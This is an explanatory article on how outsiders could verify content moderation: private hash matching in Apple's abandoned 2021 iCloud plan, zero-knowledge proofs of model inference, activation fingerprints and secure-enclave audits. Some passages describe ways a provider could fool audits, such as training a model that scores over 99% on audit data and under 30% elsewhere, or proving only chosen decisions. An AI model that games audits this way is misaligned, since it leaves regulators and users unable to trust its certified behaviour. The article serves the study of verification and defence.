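Suppose a phone holds photos of a burger and a beach, and a service's list contains the same beach photo and a photo of a receipt. To keep the arithmetic simple, let the burger's hash be 2, the beach's 3 and the receipt's 5. Each side picks a secret number, 3 for the phone and 2 for the service, and raises its own hashes to that power. The phone sends 2³ = 8 and 3³ = 27, and the service sends 3² = 9 and 5² = 25. Each side then raises the numbers it received to its own secret power:

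phone's photos: 8² = 64 and 27² = 729

service's list: 9³ = 729 and 25³ = 15,625

The order of the powers makes no difference, so the beach photo comes out as 729 on both sides. The other two results match nothing, and neither side can tell what they stand for. With numbers this small, anyone could work out the secret powers. Real protocols use a kind of arithmetic where nobody knows a feasible way to find them.

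Comparing a photo with every entry on a long list takes a lot of computation. In the version that Google's *Private Set Membership* describes, the company sorts its list into buckets by the first part of each hash, so that only one bucket has to be searched. But a device that asks for one bucket reveals part of its item's hash. Thomas, Meiklejohn and colleagues (2023), in *Robust, privacy-preserving, transparent, and auditable on-device blocklisting*, consider even a partial leak like this likely to conflict with what users of encrypted services expect.

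The basic method also finds only identical hashes, so it misses altered copies whose perceptual hashes differ slightly from the original's. *Fuzzy PSI via Oblivious Protocol Routing*, by Richardson, Rosulek and Xu, describes a variant that finds pairs that are "close enough". Kulshrestha and Mayer designed private matching specifically for perceptual hashes in *Identifying Harmful Media in End-to-End Encrypted Communication* in 2021, at about the same time as Apple.

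### Apple's plan for iCloud

Apple wanted to find known CSAM among the photos users uploaded to iCloud, without learning anything about their other photos. *The Apple PSI System* (Bhowmick, Boneh and colleagues, 2021) describes the protocol. Apple would have included the hash list in the operating system on every device, blinded like the 9 and 25 in the example.

For each upload, the phone would compute a NeuralHash and find the position that hash would have on the blinded list if it were listed. It would use the entry there to lock a voucher, a small encrypted file containing a low-resolution copy of the photo. Apple could unlock the voucher with its secret key only if that entry had been made from the photo's hash. The phone would not have the key, so neither it nor its owner could detect a match. The protocol accepts only identical hashes, although Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel describe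 Apple's design as also accepting close ones.

A further lock would keep the contents of matching vouchers closed until an account had more than a minimum number of matches, which Apple expected to set initially at 30. Each matching voucher would hold one share of the key to this lock. Just as it takes two points to determine a straight line, it takes 31 to determine a suitably chosen curve. Each share is a point on such a curve, so recovering the key takes 31 shares, and any smaller number reveals nothing about it.

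Apple could still have counted the vouchers that passed the first lock, so each phone would also have created fake matches to hide the real number. If three photos really matched and the phone had marked 20 others as fake matches, Apple would have seen 23 apparent matches and could not have told which were real. So nobody could have given an auditor a true count of an account's matches if it was below the minimum.

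Apple (2021) explained why it chose 30 in its security review of the plan. It compared 100 million innocent photos with hashes from NCMEC's collection and found three false matches. To be safe, it assumed a much higher rate of one in a million. At that rate, a library of five million photos would produce five false matches on average. If the errors were independent, the chance of reaching 30 would be about three in 100 trillion, well below Apple's target of one in a trillion. But an outsider could not repeat the test behind this assumption, because it required NCMEC's hashes.

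Apple never launched the system. *A (late) Layman's Overview of the Technology Behind Apple's CSAM Detection*, a personal blog post, reports that by early September 2021 the company had agreed to postpone the plan, and by September 2023 it had scrapped it. In August 2021, Kulshrestha and Mayer wrote in The Washington Post that they had built a similar system and concluded that the technology was dangerous.

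### What Apple offered an auditor

On a blinded list, users could not have told the entry for an abuse image from the entry for a photo of a protest, and Apple could not have checked the original images. Apple said it had no way to inspect how child-safety organisations produced their hashes, and in its review it assumed that other images might get onto the list through error or coercion.

Its main safeguard was to include a hash only if at least two organisations under different governments had supplied it, so one government could not add a protest photo by pressuring a single organisation. The rule would give less protection if the second organisation had copied the entry from the first, because only one of them would have judged the image.

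Requiring two organisations to supply each hash could also shrink the list a great deal. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection's hashes matched 1,129 links in LAION's dataset, but a list of only those hashes that the Internet Watch Foundation had also supplied could have matched 18 at most. Other pairs of organisations may overlap more, but an auditor would want to know how many genuine abuse images the rule leaves out.

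Apple also promised to publish a root hash, a single value computed from the whole blinded list, for every version of its operating system. Users could compare it with the value on their own phones. If Apple had given a dissident a special list, the two values would have differed. This check shows whether everyone has the same list, but not what is on it.

An auditor would have gone to a secure room at Apple to check where the entries came from. Each organisation would have vouched for the database it had sent, without handing over images or raw hashes, and Apple would have proved that it had combined and blinded the databases correctly. This audit would have caught any entry that Apple had added or removed, but not a protest photo that two organisations had both supplied.

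*Thoughts on child safety on commodity platforms* (2022) proposes that a service publish a root hash, so that any query would fail if the list no longer matched it. A third party would then audit the list to show that it contained only abuse images. The paper says that the audit faces legal barriers but that these should be overcome "relatively easily". This looks optimistic, since the American possession statute still had no exception for audits in August 2026.

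Apple's other safeguard was human review. Before reporting anyone, its staff would have looked at the low-resolution copies and decided whether they showed abuse, so a protest photo on the list would not have led to a report. A separate hash function would first have screened out pictures forged to match. Outsiders could not have watched either step, because both would have taken place inside Apple.

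Canetti, Ha and Kaptchuk re-examined the plan in *Analyzing Cryptography in Context* (2026). They note that critics largely accepted the security proofs but objected that the system put too much trust in Apple's operators and gave users no way to detect abuse. They also found a weakness that, as far as they know, nobody had publicly discussed. If the service stores photos with convergent encryption, which derives the key from the file itself, identical files have identical encrypted copies. Someone with access to the storage could then encrypt a known image and look for accounts that hold the same encrypted copy, even accounts with far fewer matches than the minimum. A flawless proof about the matching protocol would not have revealed this, because the storage lay outside the protocol.

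### Three checks the public could make

Most designs for such systems give outsiders very little to check. In *SoK*, a survey of moderation in encrypted services, Scheffler and Mayer identified 82 designs in which users have to rely on a promise or on secret information held by the server. They found a mention of the need for transparency in about half of these, and a concrete proposal for it in only four, including Apple's.

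Scheffler, Kulshrestha and Mayer (2023), in *Public Verification for Private Hash Matching*, developed three checks that could be added to a system like Apple's. In the most direct, outside child-safety groups would sign the hash list to show that they approve it, and anyone could verify the signature. Scheffler and Mayer say this would use threshold signatures, which are valid only if enough of the groups take part, for example three of five. A service could not then add entries by itself, and a government would have to coerce three groups instead of one.

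Unlike Apple's audit, this one requires no visit to the company. But the signature proves only that the groups approved the list. It does not show whether their reviewers looked at the images before signing, or how carefully they looked.

The service could also prove to the public that a particular lawful image is not on the list. In the earlier example, a user might ask about the burger, whose hash is 2. The service could raise 2 to its secret power, publish the result, 4, and prove that it had used the same power for the list. Anyone could then see that 4 is not among the blinded entries, 9 and 25, without learning the hashes behind them.

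A newspaper could use such a proof to check that a famous protest photo was not on the list. But the proof would still be valid if somebody had listed a cropped version with a different hash. An auditor could not use these proofs to sample the list, because each one covers only an image that somebody chose to ask about. The service would also have to limit who could request proofs. Otherwise, a refusal would suggest to offenders that an image was listed, and they could avoid sharing it.

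The remaining check is delayed notice to users. In Scheffler and colleagues' own summary, the notice goes to people whose photos matched falsely. In the later survey, it goes to everyone whose content the service saw, whether or not the match was correct. The broader notice matters because a service that notified only the users it had judged innocent would leave that judgment unchecked. The delay would give investigators time to act before a guilty user found out.

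Notice may be the most useful of the three for auditing wrong decisions, because the user still has the photo. If it shows a beach, the user can lawfully give it to an auditor, who then doesn't have to rely on the company's record. *Outside Looking In* (2022) also calls it crucial that users have some redress for false matches, because the service may assume that anything that matched is abusive. Notice doesn't help with missed matches, and a user who does have an abuse image cannot show it to an auditor to dispute its classification.

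The researchers describe their protocols as practical, efficient and compatible with existing designs. They wrote their code for Apple's abandoned system and, according to ecosyste.ms' *citp/public-verification*, last changed it in December 2022. They also say technology alone cannot fully settle whether people should trust the list or the software that uses it.

Some critics mainly feared that a list of abuse images would grow to include other things. To address this, Scheffler and Mayer point to a method by Bartusek and colleagues that lets everyone verify a limit on the number of entries. If the limit were one million, a government could not quietly add another million political images. It could still replace some existing entries, so the limit would work best together with signatures.

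### Blocking a file instead of reporting its owner

Thomas and colleagues at Google describe a design that avoids some of these problems by not reporting anyone. An app checks with a company whether a file is on a blocklist, using private set intersection so that the company does not learn which file it is. If the file is listed, the app blocks it or shows a warning.

The answer comes with proof of which organisation put the entry on the list, and a short proof, like a receipt from a transparency log, that the entry belongs to the same list every other device uses. An auditor can reconstruct the list's whole history, including entries since removed. That would reveal an improper entry that was on the list for only a week, which comparing today's list with today's root hash would miss.

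The researchers imagine two kinds of auditor. A privileged auditor can see the list and the original harmful files, and would need an arrangement with the company. An unprivileged auditor sees only what a user chooses to share, and could be a judge, a journalist or anyone else. If the app refused to send a beach photo, the user could give a journalist the photo and a record of the exchange. The journalist could use public information to confirm that the photo was on the list and identify the organisation that put it there, and the company could not plausibly deny it.

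The design uses cryptographic hashes, which make deliberate false matches impractical but miss re-saved copies of listed images. The researchers also don't address users who tamper with the app to avoid the check. So an auditor could have strong evidence about each file the app blocked and still not know how much forbidden content people had sent.

| Design | What counts as a match | Who learns of it | How outsiders could check the list |
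|---|---|---|---|
| Apple's 2021 plan | Identical perceptual hashes | Apple, once an account has enough matches | A published root hash and an audit at Apple |
| The same plan with Scheffler and colleagues' checks | Identical perceptual hashes | Apple, and later the user | Signatures from child-safety groups and proofs that chosen images are absent |
| Thomas and colleagues | Identical cryptographic hashes | The user's app | Signed entries, a full history and complaints that anyone can verify |

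Thomas and colleagues tested a fast version and one that takes up less space, and found that the fast one ran in close to real time. They take no position on whether anyone should deploy either version.

### Is a phone easier to audit than a server?

Supporters of scanning on users' devices argue that encryption otherwise hides most abuse images from everyone who could act on them. According to the Internet Watch Foundation's *Preventing the upload of child sexual abuse material*, reports of CSAM fell by around 40%, or 6.9 million, in the year after Meta encrypted Messenger in December 2023. The charity attributes the fall to weaker detection and says there is no evidence that abuse is declining. The timing makes this explanation plausible, but the number of reports alone can't confirm it.

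Supporters also argue, with good reason, that matching photos on a phone is easier to audit than matching them on a company's servers, where outsiders cannot see the software. Researchers can take apart the software on a phone, and Apple pointed out that it ships the same operating system to everyone, so what researchers find on one phone should hold for the rest. They could have confirmed that the matcher compared photos only with the blinded list and ran only on photos bound for iCloud.

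Opponents reply that outsiders still could not have checked the most important parts. Researchers could inspect the code that reads the list but not the images behind its entries, and Apple would have opened the vouchers and reviewed the pictures on its own premises. Critics also expected foreign governments to demand that Apple look for other material. Apple said it would refuse and that auditors could confirm this from the list.

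The objection was sound, because Apple's proposal required users to accept a new kind of search based on assurances they mostly could not check. Signatures from several child-safety groups would answer part of the objection, but less of it if all the groups depended on the same government for money or for permission to hold abuse images. Scheffler and Mayer tried to treat the dispute evenhandedly, and concluded in 2023 that systems which disclose users' encrypted content did not yet offer enough assurance to deploy.

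A company could adopt several of these checks without scanning anyone's phone. Scheffler and Mayer suggest using cryptographic proofs of this kind in unencrypted services too. A company that already matches uploads on its servers could publish a root hash of its list, have child-safety groups sign it, and notify users of matches. None of this would give the company access to anything it does not already have. Scheffler and Mayer also call for research into ways to collect overall statistics privately, which could let the public verify a claim about how often a matcher is wrong. When they wrote, few researchers had worked on this for encrypted moderation.

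### New images

All of these proofs depend on a list that exists before the user uploads anything. A child-safety group can sign an entry that its reviewers have had a chance to check, but it can't sign a classifier's future decisions. Thomas and colleagues therefore limit their design to known harmful content. They say finding new material often relies on classifiers, near matches or human review, all of which need direct access to the content or further safeguards against false alarms.

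Apple's current child-safety features include a classifier of this kind. Apple's *Expanded Protections* explains that software on a child's device checks images and videos for nudity, and that no indication of what it detects leaves the device. Apple announced an early version in 2021 alongside the iCloud plan, and said the classifier was part of the same operating system that researchers can inspect. A root hash could show that every phone has the same classifier, and an auditor could test a copy on lawful pictures. But if the classifier wrongly flagged a child's holiday photo, the auditor would have no list entry to trace and no organisation that had approved the decision, and would hear of the error only if the family complained.

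## Can a cryptographic proof show which model made a decision?

When a classifier flags a photo that isn't on any hash list, the provider's log may include the model's name and a score, but the provider wrote both. An auditor with the photo and the model could run the model again and compare the scores. But usually the auditor isn't allowed to see the photo, and the provider won't hand over the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) because they are a trade secret.

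A zero-knowledge proof could get around both obstacles, because it convinces the auditor that a statement is true without revealing anything else about the data behind it. Here, the statement would be that a particular model produced a particular result from a particular image. Researchers call this a proof of inference, since inference means running a model on an input.

### How a score becomes a set of equations

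A tiny classifier might describe each photo with two numbers, multiply the first by a weight of 2 and the second by a weight of 4, and add the results. The provider removes any photo that scores more than 20. A user uploads a photo with the numbers 3 and 5, so it scores 26 and the provider removes it.

The provider has already published a commitment to the weights, which fixes them without revealing them. It now publishes a commitment to the photo's two numbers as well. Then it breaks the calculation into small steps and commits to the result of each one:

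*a* = 2 × 3 = 6

*b* = 4 × 5 = 20

*s* = *a* + *b* = 26

Real classifiers also contain steps other than addition and multiplication, such as replacing negative numbers with zero. Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues (2025) explain in *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* that the provider handles these steps by proving that each input and its output appear together in a precomputed table.

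The provider also uses a table to prove that the score is over the removal limit, meaning that *s* − 20 is positive. It shows that the result, 6, is in a table of the numbers from 1 to 100. Without the table, a score of 18 could pass too, because proof systems calculate with remainders after division by a large prime number *p*. In that arithmetic, −2 is the same as *p* − 2, which looks like a huge positive number. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a system for language models that sets bounds on every step to prevent this.

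A real model has far too many steps for the auditor to check each one. The auditor can combine them instead. Write *w*₁ and *w*₂ for the weights and *x*₁ and *x*₂ for the photo's numbers. The errors in the three steps are

*e*₁ = *a* − *w*₁*x*₁,  *e*₂ = *b* − *w*₂*x*₂,  *e*₃ = *s* − *a* − *b*

and all of them should be zero. After the provider has made its commitments, the auditor picks a random number *r* and checks whether

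*e*₁ + *r* *e*₂ + *r*² *e*₃ = 0

If every error is zero, the equation holds for any *r*. If any error is nonzero, it holds for at most two values of *r*, and the auditor is very unlikely to pick one of them. Solberg's system draws such numbers from about 2¹²⁴ possibilities.

Suppose the provider removed a beach photo that has the numbers 3 and 3 and scores only 18. To justify the removal, it claims that *b* was 20 instead of 12. Then *e*₂ is 8 and the other errors are zero, so the check equals 8*r*, and the false claim passes only if *r* happens to be 0.

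The auditor can do this without seeing the numbers because some commitments allow arithmetic. If the commitment to a number *n* were 2ⁿ, anyone could multiply 2⁶ by 2²⁰, get 2²⁶, and conclude that the first two hidden numbers add up to the third. Real systems use arithmetic that is hard to reverse, as private hash matching does, and mix in a random value. Checking the multiplication of hidden numbers takes a more elaborate method.

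The provider usually computes *r* itself by hashing its commitments, so it can't choose a convenient value. Anyone can verify the proof later without contacting the provider. In this example, the auditor would learn that the hidden photo scored more than 20 under the hidden weights, but not the score itself.

### What the proof leaves open

A valid proof shows that the committed classifier gives the committed image a score above the limit, but not that the classifier made the decision. Song (2026) writes in *FlashProve-Next* that the claim in a similar system is that the provider holds a correct record of the computation, not that a particular machine did the work at a particular time. A moderator or a cheaper model could have removed the photo, and the provider could have run the committed classifier afterwards. The proof would still be valid if the score was above the limit of 20.

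This is less of a weakness than it sounds, because if the committed classifier would have removed the photo anyway, the outcome followed the provider's stated rule. But if the provider chose which decisions to prove, it could pick only those that matched the classifier's output, so the auditor has to choose them.

The provider could also commit to the wrong image. It could prove that the classifier flagged an abuse image when the user had uploaded a photo of a beach. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, distinguish proving that a program ran correctly from proving that it received the right data. Other tools can show that data came from a stated source, but not that the source was accurate.

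If the service sent each user a receipt with the commitment and its random value, the person who uploaded the beach photo could check that the commitment matched the photo. Someone who had uploaded a real abuse image would have little reason to check, but the removal was probably right in that case.

A proof covers one decision, so it can't reveal uploads that the classifier never examined, just as signatures can't reveal requests missing from a refusal log. It also doesn't show how well the classifier works, since one that flagged every beach photo would still produce valid proofs.

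The provider needs the image to make the proof, so it has to either prove each decision before deleting the image or keep the image in case an auditor asks for a proof. Keeping the image may be unlawful, and proving every decision takes a lot of computation.

Proof systems also tend to change the model. Most models calculate with floating-point numbers, which are rounded decimals, while proofs need exact whole numbers. The conversion often does little harm to an image classifier. In *ZKTorch* (Chen, Tang and Kang, 2025), it lowered the accuracy of ResNet-50, a common classifier, from 76.5% to 76.0%. The effect on language models can be larger. Solberg's whole-number version of one model had the same most likely next token as the original at only 86.3% of positions.

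Solberg says the provider should use the whole-number version for its real decisions. Otherwise, an honest provider may be unable to prove a decision it made correctly. A photo that scored 20.1 in the original classifier might score 19.9 in the converted one, and an auditor could mistake the missing proof for evidence of cheating. Song raises this objection to most existing systems.

### From an hour and three quarters to nine seconds

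Chen, Tang and Kang built ZKTorch to handle many kinds of model. It proves the layers of a model one after another and folds the results into a smaller proof. They ran it on a server with 64 processor threads and 4 terabytes of memory.

Newer systems use graphics processors and focus on language models. They include Sable, by Solberg, and FlashProve, which Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced on 2 November. The figures for FlashProve in the table come from Solberg.

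| System | Model | Parameters | Input | Time to prove | Size of proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZKTorch | ResNet-50 | 25.6 million | One small image | 1 hour 45 minutes | 85 KB |
| ZKTorch | LLaMA-2-7B | 7 billion | 1 token | 44 minutes | 23 MB |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 32 billion | 4,096 tokens | 92.5 seconds | 141 MB |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick | 401 billion, about 16 billion used per token | 1,024 tokens | About 9 seconds, averaged over a batch of 24 | 19 MB |

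Progress on cryptographic proofs for language models has been very fast, although the systems use different hardware and prove different things. By default, FlashProve checks only one token of the model's output per proof, while Sable checks the whole reply. Sable is not zero-knowledge, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would leak a secret model's weights. Sable is therefore meant for models whose weights are already public.

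Proving time depends more on the amount of calculation than on the number of parameters. ResNet-50 has less than 1% as many parameters as LLaMA-2-7B, but it applies them repeatedly across the image, so ZKTorch took longer to prove it. The extreme case, a model for three-dimensional medical scans with only 19 million parameters, took six and a half days to prove and four hours to verify.

This matters for image moderation because the fast new systems were not built for image classifiers. At ZKTorch's speed, a service receiving a million photos a day would need about 73,000 such servers to prove every decision. But one server could prove 100 removals picked by an auditor in just over a week. Scaramuzza and colleagues likewise conclude that full zero-knowledge proofs suit audits on demand, and that methods that need less computation suit continuous checking.

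A modest random sample can be enough to detect removals that the committed classifier would not have made. Suppose the classifier would have left up 5% of the photos the provider removed. The chance that 60 randomly chosen removals would include none of these is 0.95⁶⁰, or about one in 22. The provider would have to commit to its list of decisions before the auditor drew the sample.

### Cheaper proofs that check less

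Even on graphics processors, proving takes far longer than running the model. Solberg reports that a Sable proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens, and puts the price at 6.4 cents for a 4,096-token request. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives FlashProve's overhead as 70 to 95 times.

Song's system, FlashProve-Next, reduces the work by proving only randomly chosen parts of the computation. If a fraction *σ* of it is wrong, the chance that *k* random checks find at least one error is

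1 − (1 − *σ*)^*k*

If half the computation were wrong, ten checks would miss the errors about once in a thousand attempts. A dishonest provider could retry in private until the checks missed them, so the version that anyone can verify uses 315 checks by default. Reliably catching a provider that got only a tenth of the computation wrong would take 2,073 checks.

The tradeoff is a looser guarantee. At Song's default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the computation on every response and still pass. Song argues that the usual ways of saving money, such as switching to a smaller model, affect far more than half. That may be right for customers checking whether they got the model they paid for, but a provider that wanted to change a single moderation decision might need to alter much less. Song also explicitly excludes small tampering with the output by a provider that has run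 the full computation. The system is still slow, taking 450 seconds to prove a response from a model with only 0.6 billion parameters.

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes an even faster method. The provider commits to all of a model's intermediate results in 5.8 milliseconds and later opens a few of them for the verifier, who checks them in 12 milliseconds. An earlier zero-knowledge system, zkLLM, took 388 seconds to generate a proof for a 7-billion-parameter model and 2.4 seconds to verify it. The faster proof is larger, at about 3.4 MB against 183 kB, and it contains some of the model's weights and intermediate results, so it provides less of the secrecy that an audit of forbidden content needs.

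The size of a proof can reveal something about a secret model. *NanoZK* (2026) avoids this with a separate proof of 3.2 to 3.7 KB for each part of a model, whatever its dimensions. The experiments used small dimensions, and as these increased, it took longer to prove attention, the part of a language model that relates words to one another.

### Are such proofs ready for an audit?

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed 20 ways to govern AI systems in use and rated zero-knowledge proofs of inference "Requires R&D". That rating means the basic research exists but key components are missing, and the technology is roughly five to ten years away. None of the four vendors in the review, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon Web Services, offered such proofs.

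The review is dated 10 September 2026, but its vendor documents date from May, before Anthropic released FlashProve. Ansari described the overhead as "orders of magnitude beyond commercial viability". An overhead of 41 to 95 times is still too high for every request, but probably not for a few hundred selected by an auditor. The estimate of five to ten years looks too long for sampled audits of language models. It may be more realistic for a complete commercial service, since FlashProve is an open-source prototype.

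A more awkward gap is that the newest systems were mostly designed for customers, who already have the prompt and the reply. Solberg's proof concerns a given prompt and reply, and Song's verifier also starts with the request and the visible response. An auditor of forbidden content may have neither and would need a proof about a prompt that stays hidden behind a commitment. This is possible in principle, and ZKTorch commits to its inputs, but the speeds reported for the newer systems don't show how long such a proof would take.

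For a generator, the proof would also have to cover the provider's hidden instructions, such as a tutoring company's rule against answering questions from an exam in progress. Song's design commits to the hidden instructions along with the model, so the provider could not secretly swap them when making the proof.

### A 99% certificate for a model that is usually wrong

An auditor could also use these proofs to certify a whole model. The provider would prove that its committed classifier reached a certain accuracy on the auditor's test images, then prove that later decisions came from the same classifier. This would stop the provider from passing the audit with one model and then using another. Scaramuzza and colleagues compare such a switch to the Volkswagen scandal, in which cars ran differently during emissions tests than on the road.

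Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) found in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* that a dishonest provider can cheat an audit without switching models. If it knows the audit data beforehand, it can prepare training data that produces a model which does well on the audit and badly elsewhere. In one experiment, the certified model was more than 99% accurate on the audit data but less than 30% accurate on new data of the same kind.

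The cryptography worked as intended. The provider used the same model in the audit and afterwards, trained it by the proper procedure, and proved its score correctly. But the assumption that good results on the audit data would carry over to other data was wrong. A regulator who relied on such a certificate would know how the classifier treated the audit images but almost nothing about how it treated users' uploads.

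Luck and colleagues got similar results with certificates of fairness and of privacy in training. Simple statistical comparisons of the training data with the audit data did not expose the manipulation. They examined nine published certification schemes and found six at least partly vulnerable. For three of the six, the vulnerability depends on how an auditor would use the scheme, because the designers left out some details, though they did describe audits with public data.

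An honest provider would not do this deliberately, but a certificate based on a public test collection could still overstate its classifier's accuracy. Such collections are convenient to test on, and companies often train on whatever is public.

The auditor can prevent this by testing on data that is independent of both the model and its training data. The provider has to commit to its model before it learns anything about the test, and the auditor has to replace the images once the provider has seen many of them. Luck and colleagues prove that under these conditions a model passes only if it has the certified property, within a small margin of error. Even a test on 100 new images would have exposed the model in their experiment, because a classifier that is right 30% of the time has less than a one in 10,000 chance of getting at least half of them right.

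An auditor can easily collect new holiday photos and count how many the classifier would wrongly remove. Measuring how many abuse images it misses is much harder, because the auditor can't lawfully collect them and the provider may have trained the classifier on those already on hash lists. Only bodies that receive new abuse images, such as the Internet Watch Foundation, are likely to have a steady supply.

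The guarantee also applies only to the kind of data the auditor sampled. A classifier that passed on holiday photos could still do badly on medical ones, and a test from 2024 would contain few of the AI-generated videos that analysts now find in the thousands. Luck and colleagues therefore argue for continuously sampling new test data. This would suit moderation, because both the uploads and the models change often.

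### Running the model again

A verifier can also check a model's work by repeating it, which takes much less computation than producing a cryptographic proof. As a model processes an input, each layer produces numbers called activations. The provider can save a short fingerprint of them, and the verifier can later run the same model on the same input and check whether the new activations match the fingerprint.

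In a simplified example, a layer produces the activations 0.2, 7.1, 0.4 and 5.3, and the fingerprint records only the two largest values and their positions. A verifier who repeats the calculation and gets 7.09 and 5.31 in the same positions would accept the result. If the provider had used a smaller model instead, the largest values would probably be different or in other positions.

The comparison has to allow small differences, so a cryptographic hash of the activations would not work. Floating-point results depend slightly on the order of the calculation, which can change with the hardware or with how many requests the computer handles at once. On an ordinary computer, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes to 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) comes to 0.6, and the hashes of these two results would be entirely different.

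TOPLOC, a fingerprinting scheme from 2025, stores 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, and the verifier runs the model only once. The check is approximate and statistical, as Solberg notes, whereas a proof concerns an exact computation. An auditor would have to decide how large a difference to tolerate, and a provider could make changes within that margin.

Unlike a fingerprint, a proof lets the auditor check a result without the input or the weights. Song says that TOPLOC and related schemes such as DiFR and SVIP work when the verifier has the weights, the readable input and the sampling seed, which determines the model's random choices of words. The verifier can't use a hash of the prompt instead, because every activation depends on the input and the model can't run on a hash.

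This rules out fingerprints for most audits where the auditor isn't allowed to see the material. They could still help with some complaints. If a generator with public weights refused a nurse's question about overdoses, the nurse could give the auditor the prompt. If the provider also supplied its hidden instructions and the seed, the auditor could check whether the stated model had produced the refusal.

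A model's last hidden states can reveal the prompt, so giving them to the auditor in place of the prompt may not keep it private. These are the activations from which the model predicts the next word, and an auditor who had them could repeat only that final step. In 2026, researchers who had the last-layer hidden states of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, recovered up to 97.5% of ten-token prompts exactly. Most of their mistakes involved common words such as "the" and "of", and they recovered the words that carried the meaning almost perfectly. They could also tell from the search itself when a recovery had probably failed.

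The researchers got this result with short prompts on one old model, using its complete hidden states. A TOPLOC fingerprint holds far less information. But a 258-byte fingerprint has 2,064 bits, and a 32-token text needs only about 500, so the fingerprint's small size does not by itself guarantee that the text can't be recovered. Until researchers have tested how much text such fingerprints reveal, a provider would be wise to restrict access to them as it would to embeddings.

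## Can the auditor's test run where the material is already held?

A provider that removes an image often keeps it for a while. US law, for example, requires a company to preserve for a year what it reported to NCMEC. An auditor could run the test where the provider stores the image instead of asking for a copy or settling for a hash. The test could be a program that returns only totals, or a review by someone legally allowed to view the image.

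### How a program can prove where it ran

If the auditor's program ran on the provider's ordinary computers, the provider could change the program or its results. A secure enclave, which is a protected part of a processor, prevents this. It runs code on data that the computer's operator cannot read, and it can attest to (prove with a signature) which code it ran.

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, used an enclave to test an AI model for a company and an auditor who do not trust each other. The company wants to keep its model's weights secret, and the auditor wants to keep the test questions secret so that the company can't prepare for them. A regulator agrees the test with the auditor beforehand. The audit then takes six steps:

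1. The enclave starts from published software and creates a fresh pair of keys. Anyone can encrypt data with the public key, but only the enclave can decrypt it.
2. The chip hashes its firmware and the software it has loaded. It signs these hashes, together with the public key, using a built-in secret key that nobody should be able to extract.
3. The company and the auditor compare the hashes with those of the published software and check the chip maker's signature. If someone had added a line of code to copy the auditor's questions, the hashes would differ.
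4. The company encrypts its model, and the auditor encrypts the test, so that only this enclave can open them.
5. The enclave runs the test and releases a single overall result.
6. The enclave signs a statement that ties the result to hashes of the model and the test, and publishes it in a transparency log.

When the company offers the model to the public, another enclave can check the model's hash before loading it. Each user then gets an attestation that the answer came from the model the auditor tested. This attestation is reliable only if the chip is secure, whereas a zero-knowledge proof can establish much the same thing by mathematics alone.

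### From a model to a store of decisions

Schnabl and colleagues tested a model, but an auditor could adapt their steps to check a company's past decisions. Suppose a platform removed 50,000 images last month and logged a cryptographic hash, a perceptual hash and the matching list entry for each. The auditor's program could open every file inside the enclave, recompute both hashes and compare them with the log, without anyone looking at the images. It might report that 49,800 files matched the log, 150 did not, and 50 were missing.

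This check needs the logged cryptographic hashes because an enclave processes whatever files it receives. A platform could load only genuine abuse images, and the enclave would correctly attest that the program had found no errors. If the platform had registered its log entries before the audit began, the program would detect the swap because the files' hashes would not match the log.

The program could also run the auditor's own classifier on uploads that the platform allowed, and count how many it flags. That count would be an estimate, because that classifier makes mistakes too. Stockwell, Wake and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy-preserving Moderation of Illegal Online Content*, concluded that automated moderation still needs an expert human, because automated systems struggle with complex material and with content unlike their training data.

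Even totals can reveal something about individuals. If the program finds 212 matches among all users, and 211 when the auditor runs it again without one particular user, the auditor knows that this user had a match. A platform could prevent this by limiting the number of runs, refusing to report on small groups, or adding a little random noise to each total.

The auditor could also hide information in the total on purpose. For example, a program could report an even number if a certain politician had uploaded an abuse image and an odd number otherwise. The platform would want to read the program first, but doing so could reveal what the auditor was looking for. In Schnabl and colleagues' design, the regulator approves the code, which partly resolves this conflict. Limiting the output to one overall result also helps, because a single number can't contain a photograph.

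### What the prototype cost

Schnabl and colleagues ran a small version of Llama 3.1, Meta's open language model, in an enclave on Amazon's cloud. They used 500 prompts for each of three benchmarks, covering multiple-choice questions, summaries and toxic conversations. For comparison, they also ran the model without an enclave on the same kind of processor and on a graphics processor.

| Where the model ran | Price per 100,000 tokens | Tokens per second | Correct multiple-choice answers | Toxic replies |
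|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave, 4 processor cores | $5.80 | 1.84 | 51.4% | 2.4% |
| No enclave, 4 cores | $2.61 | 2.04 | 52.6% | 2.0% |
| No enclave, 8 cores | $3.01 | 3.54 | 48.6% | 1.7% |
| No enclave, graphics processor | $0.12 | 202 | 58.9% | 2.6% |

The researchers summarise the enclave's cost as 2.2 times that of an ordinary processor and 21.7 times that of a graphics processor. By their own prices, the second figure should be about 48, because an ordinary processor without an enclave already costs about 21.7 times as much as a graphics processor.

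The enclave slowed the model by only about 10%. It doubled the cost, mainly because it needed a larger rented machine. The rest of the overhead came from running without a graphics processor. Some graphics processors now support enclaves, and the researchers expect that using one could reduce the overhead to as little as fivefold, but they did not build that version.

The enclave probably did not cause the drop in accuracy either. To fit the model into limited memory, the researchers stored its weights less precisely, and this compressed model scored about the same with and without an enclave. A company could therefore audit a compressed model and offer the public the full one. The enclave can prove that the company made the compressed model from the full one, but not that the two behave alike.

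An audit of hash matching would need much less computation. At PhotoDNA's target speed of under two milliseconds per image, a computer could hash 50,000 images in under two minutes. Decrypting and loading the files would take longer, but processing time is unlikely to be the main obstacle.

OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops software for studying private data, had already used enclaves to evaluate models in 2023. Schnabl and colleagues say this work lacked generality and was hard to reproduce.

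### Trusting the chip maker

Anyone who relies on an attestation has to trust the hardware's maker, because it controls the signing keys. In the prototype, the maker was Amazon, which also ran the computers. If Amazon had used the same system to check its million reports to NCMEC, outsiders would still have had to trust Amazon about the result.

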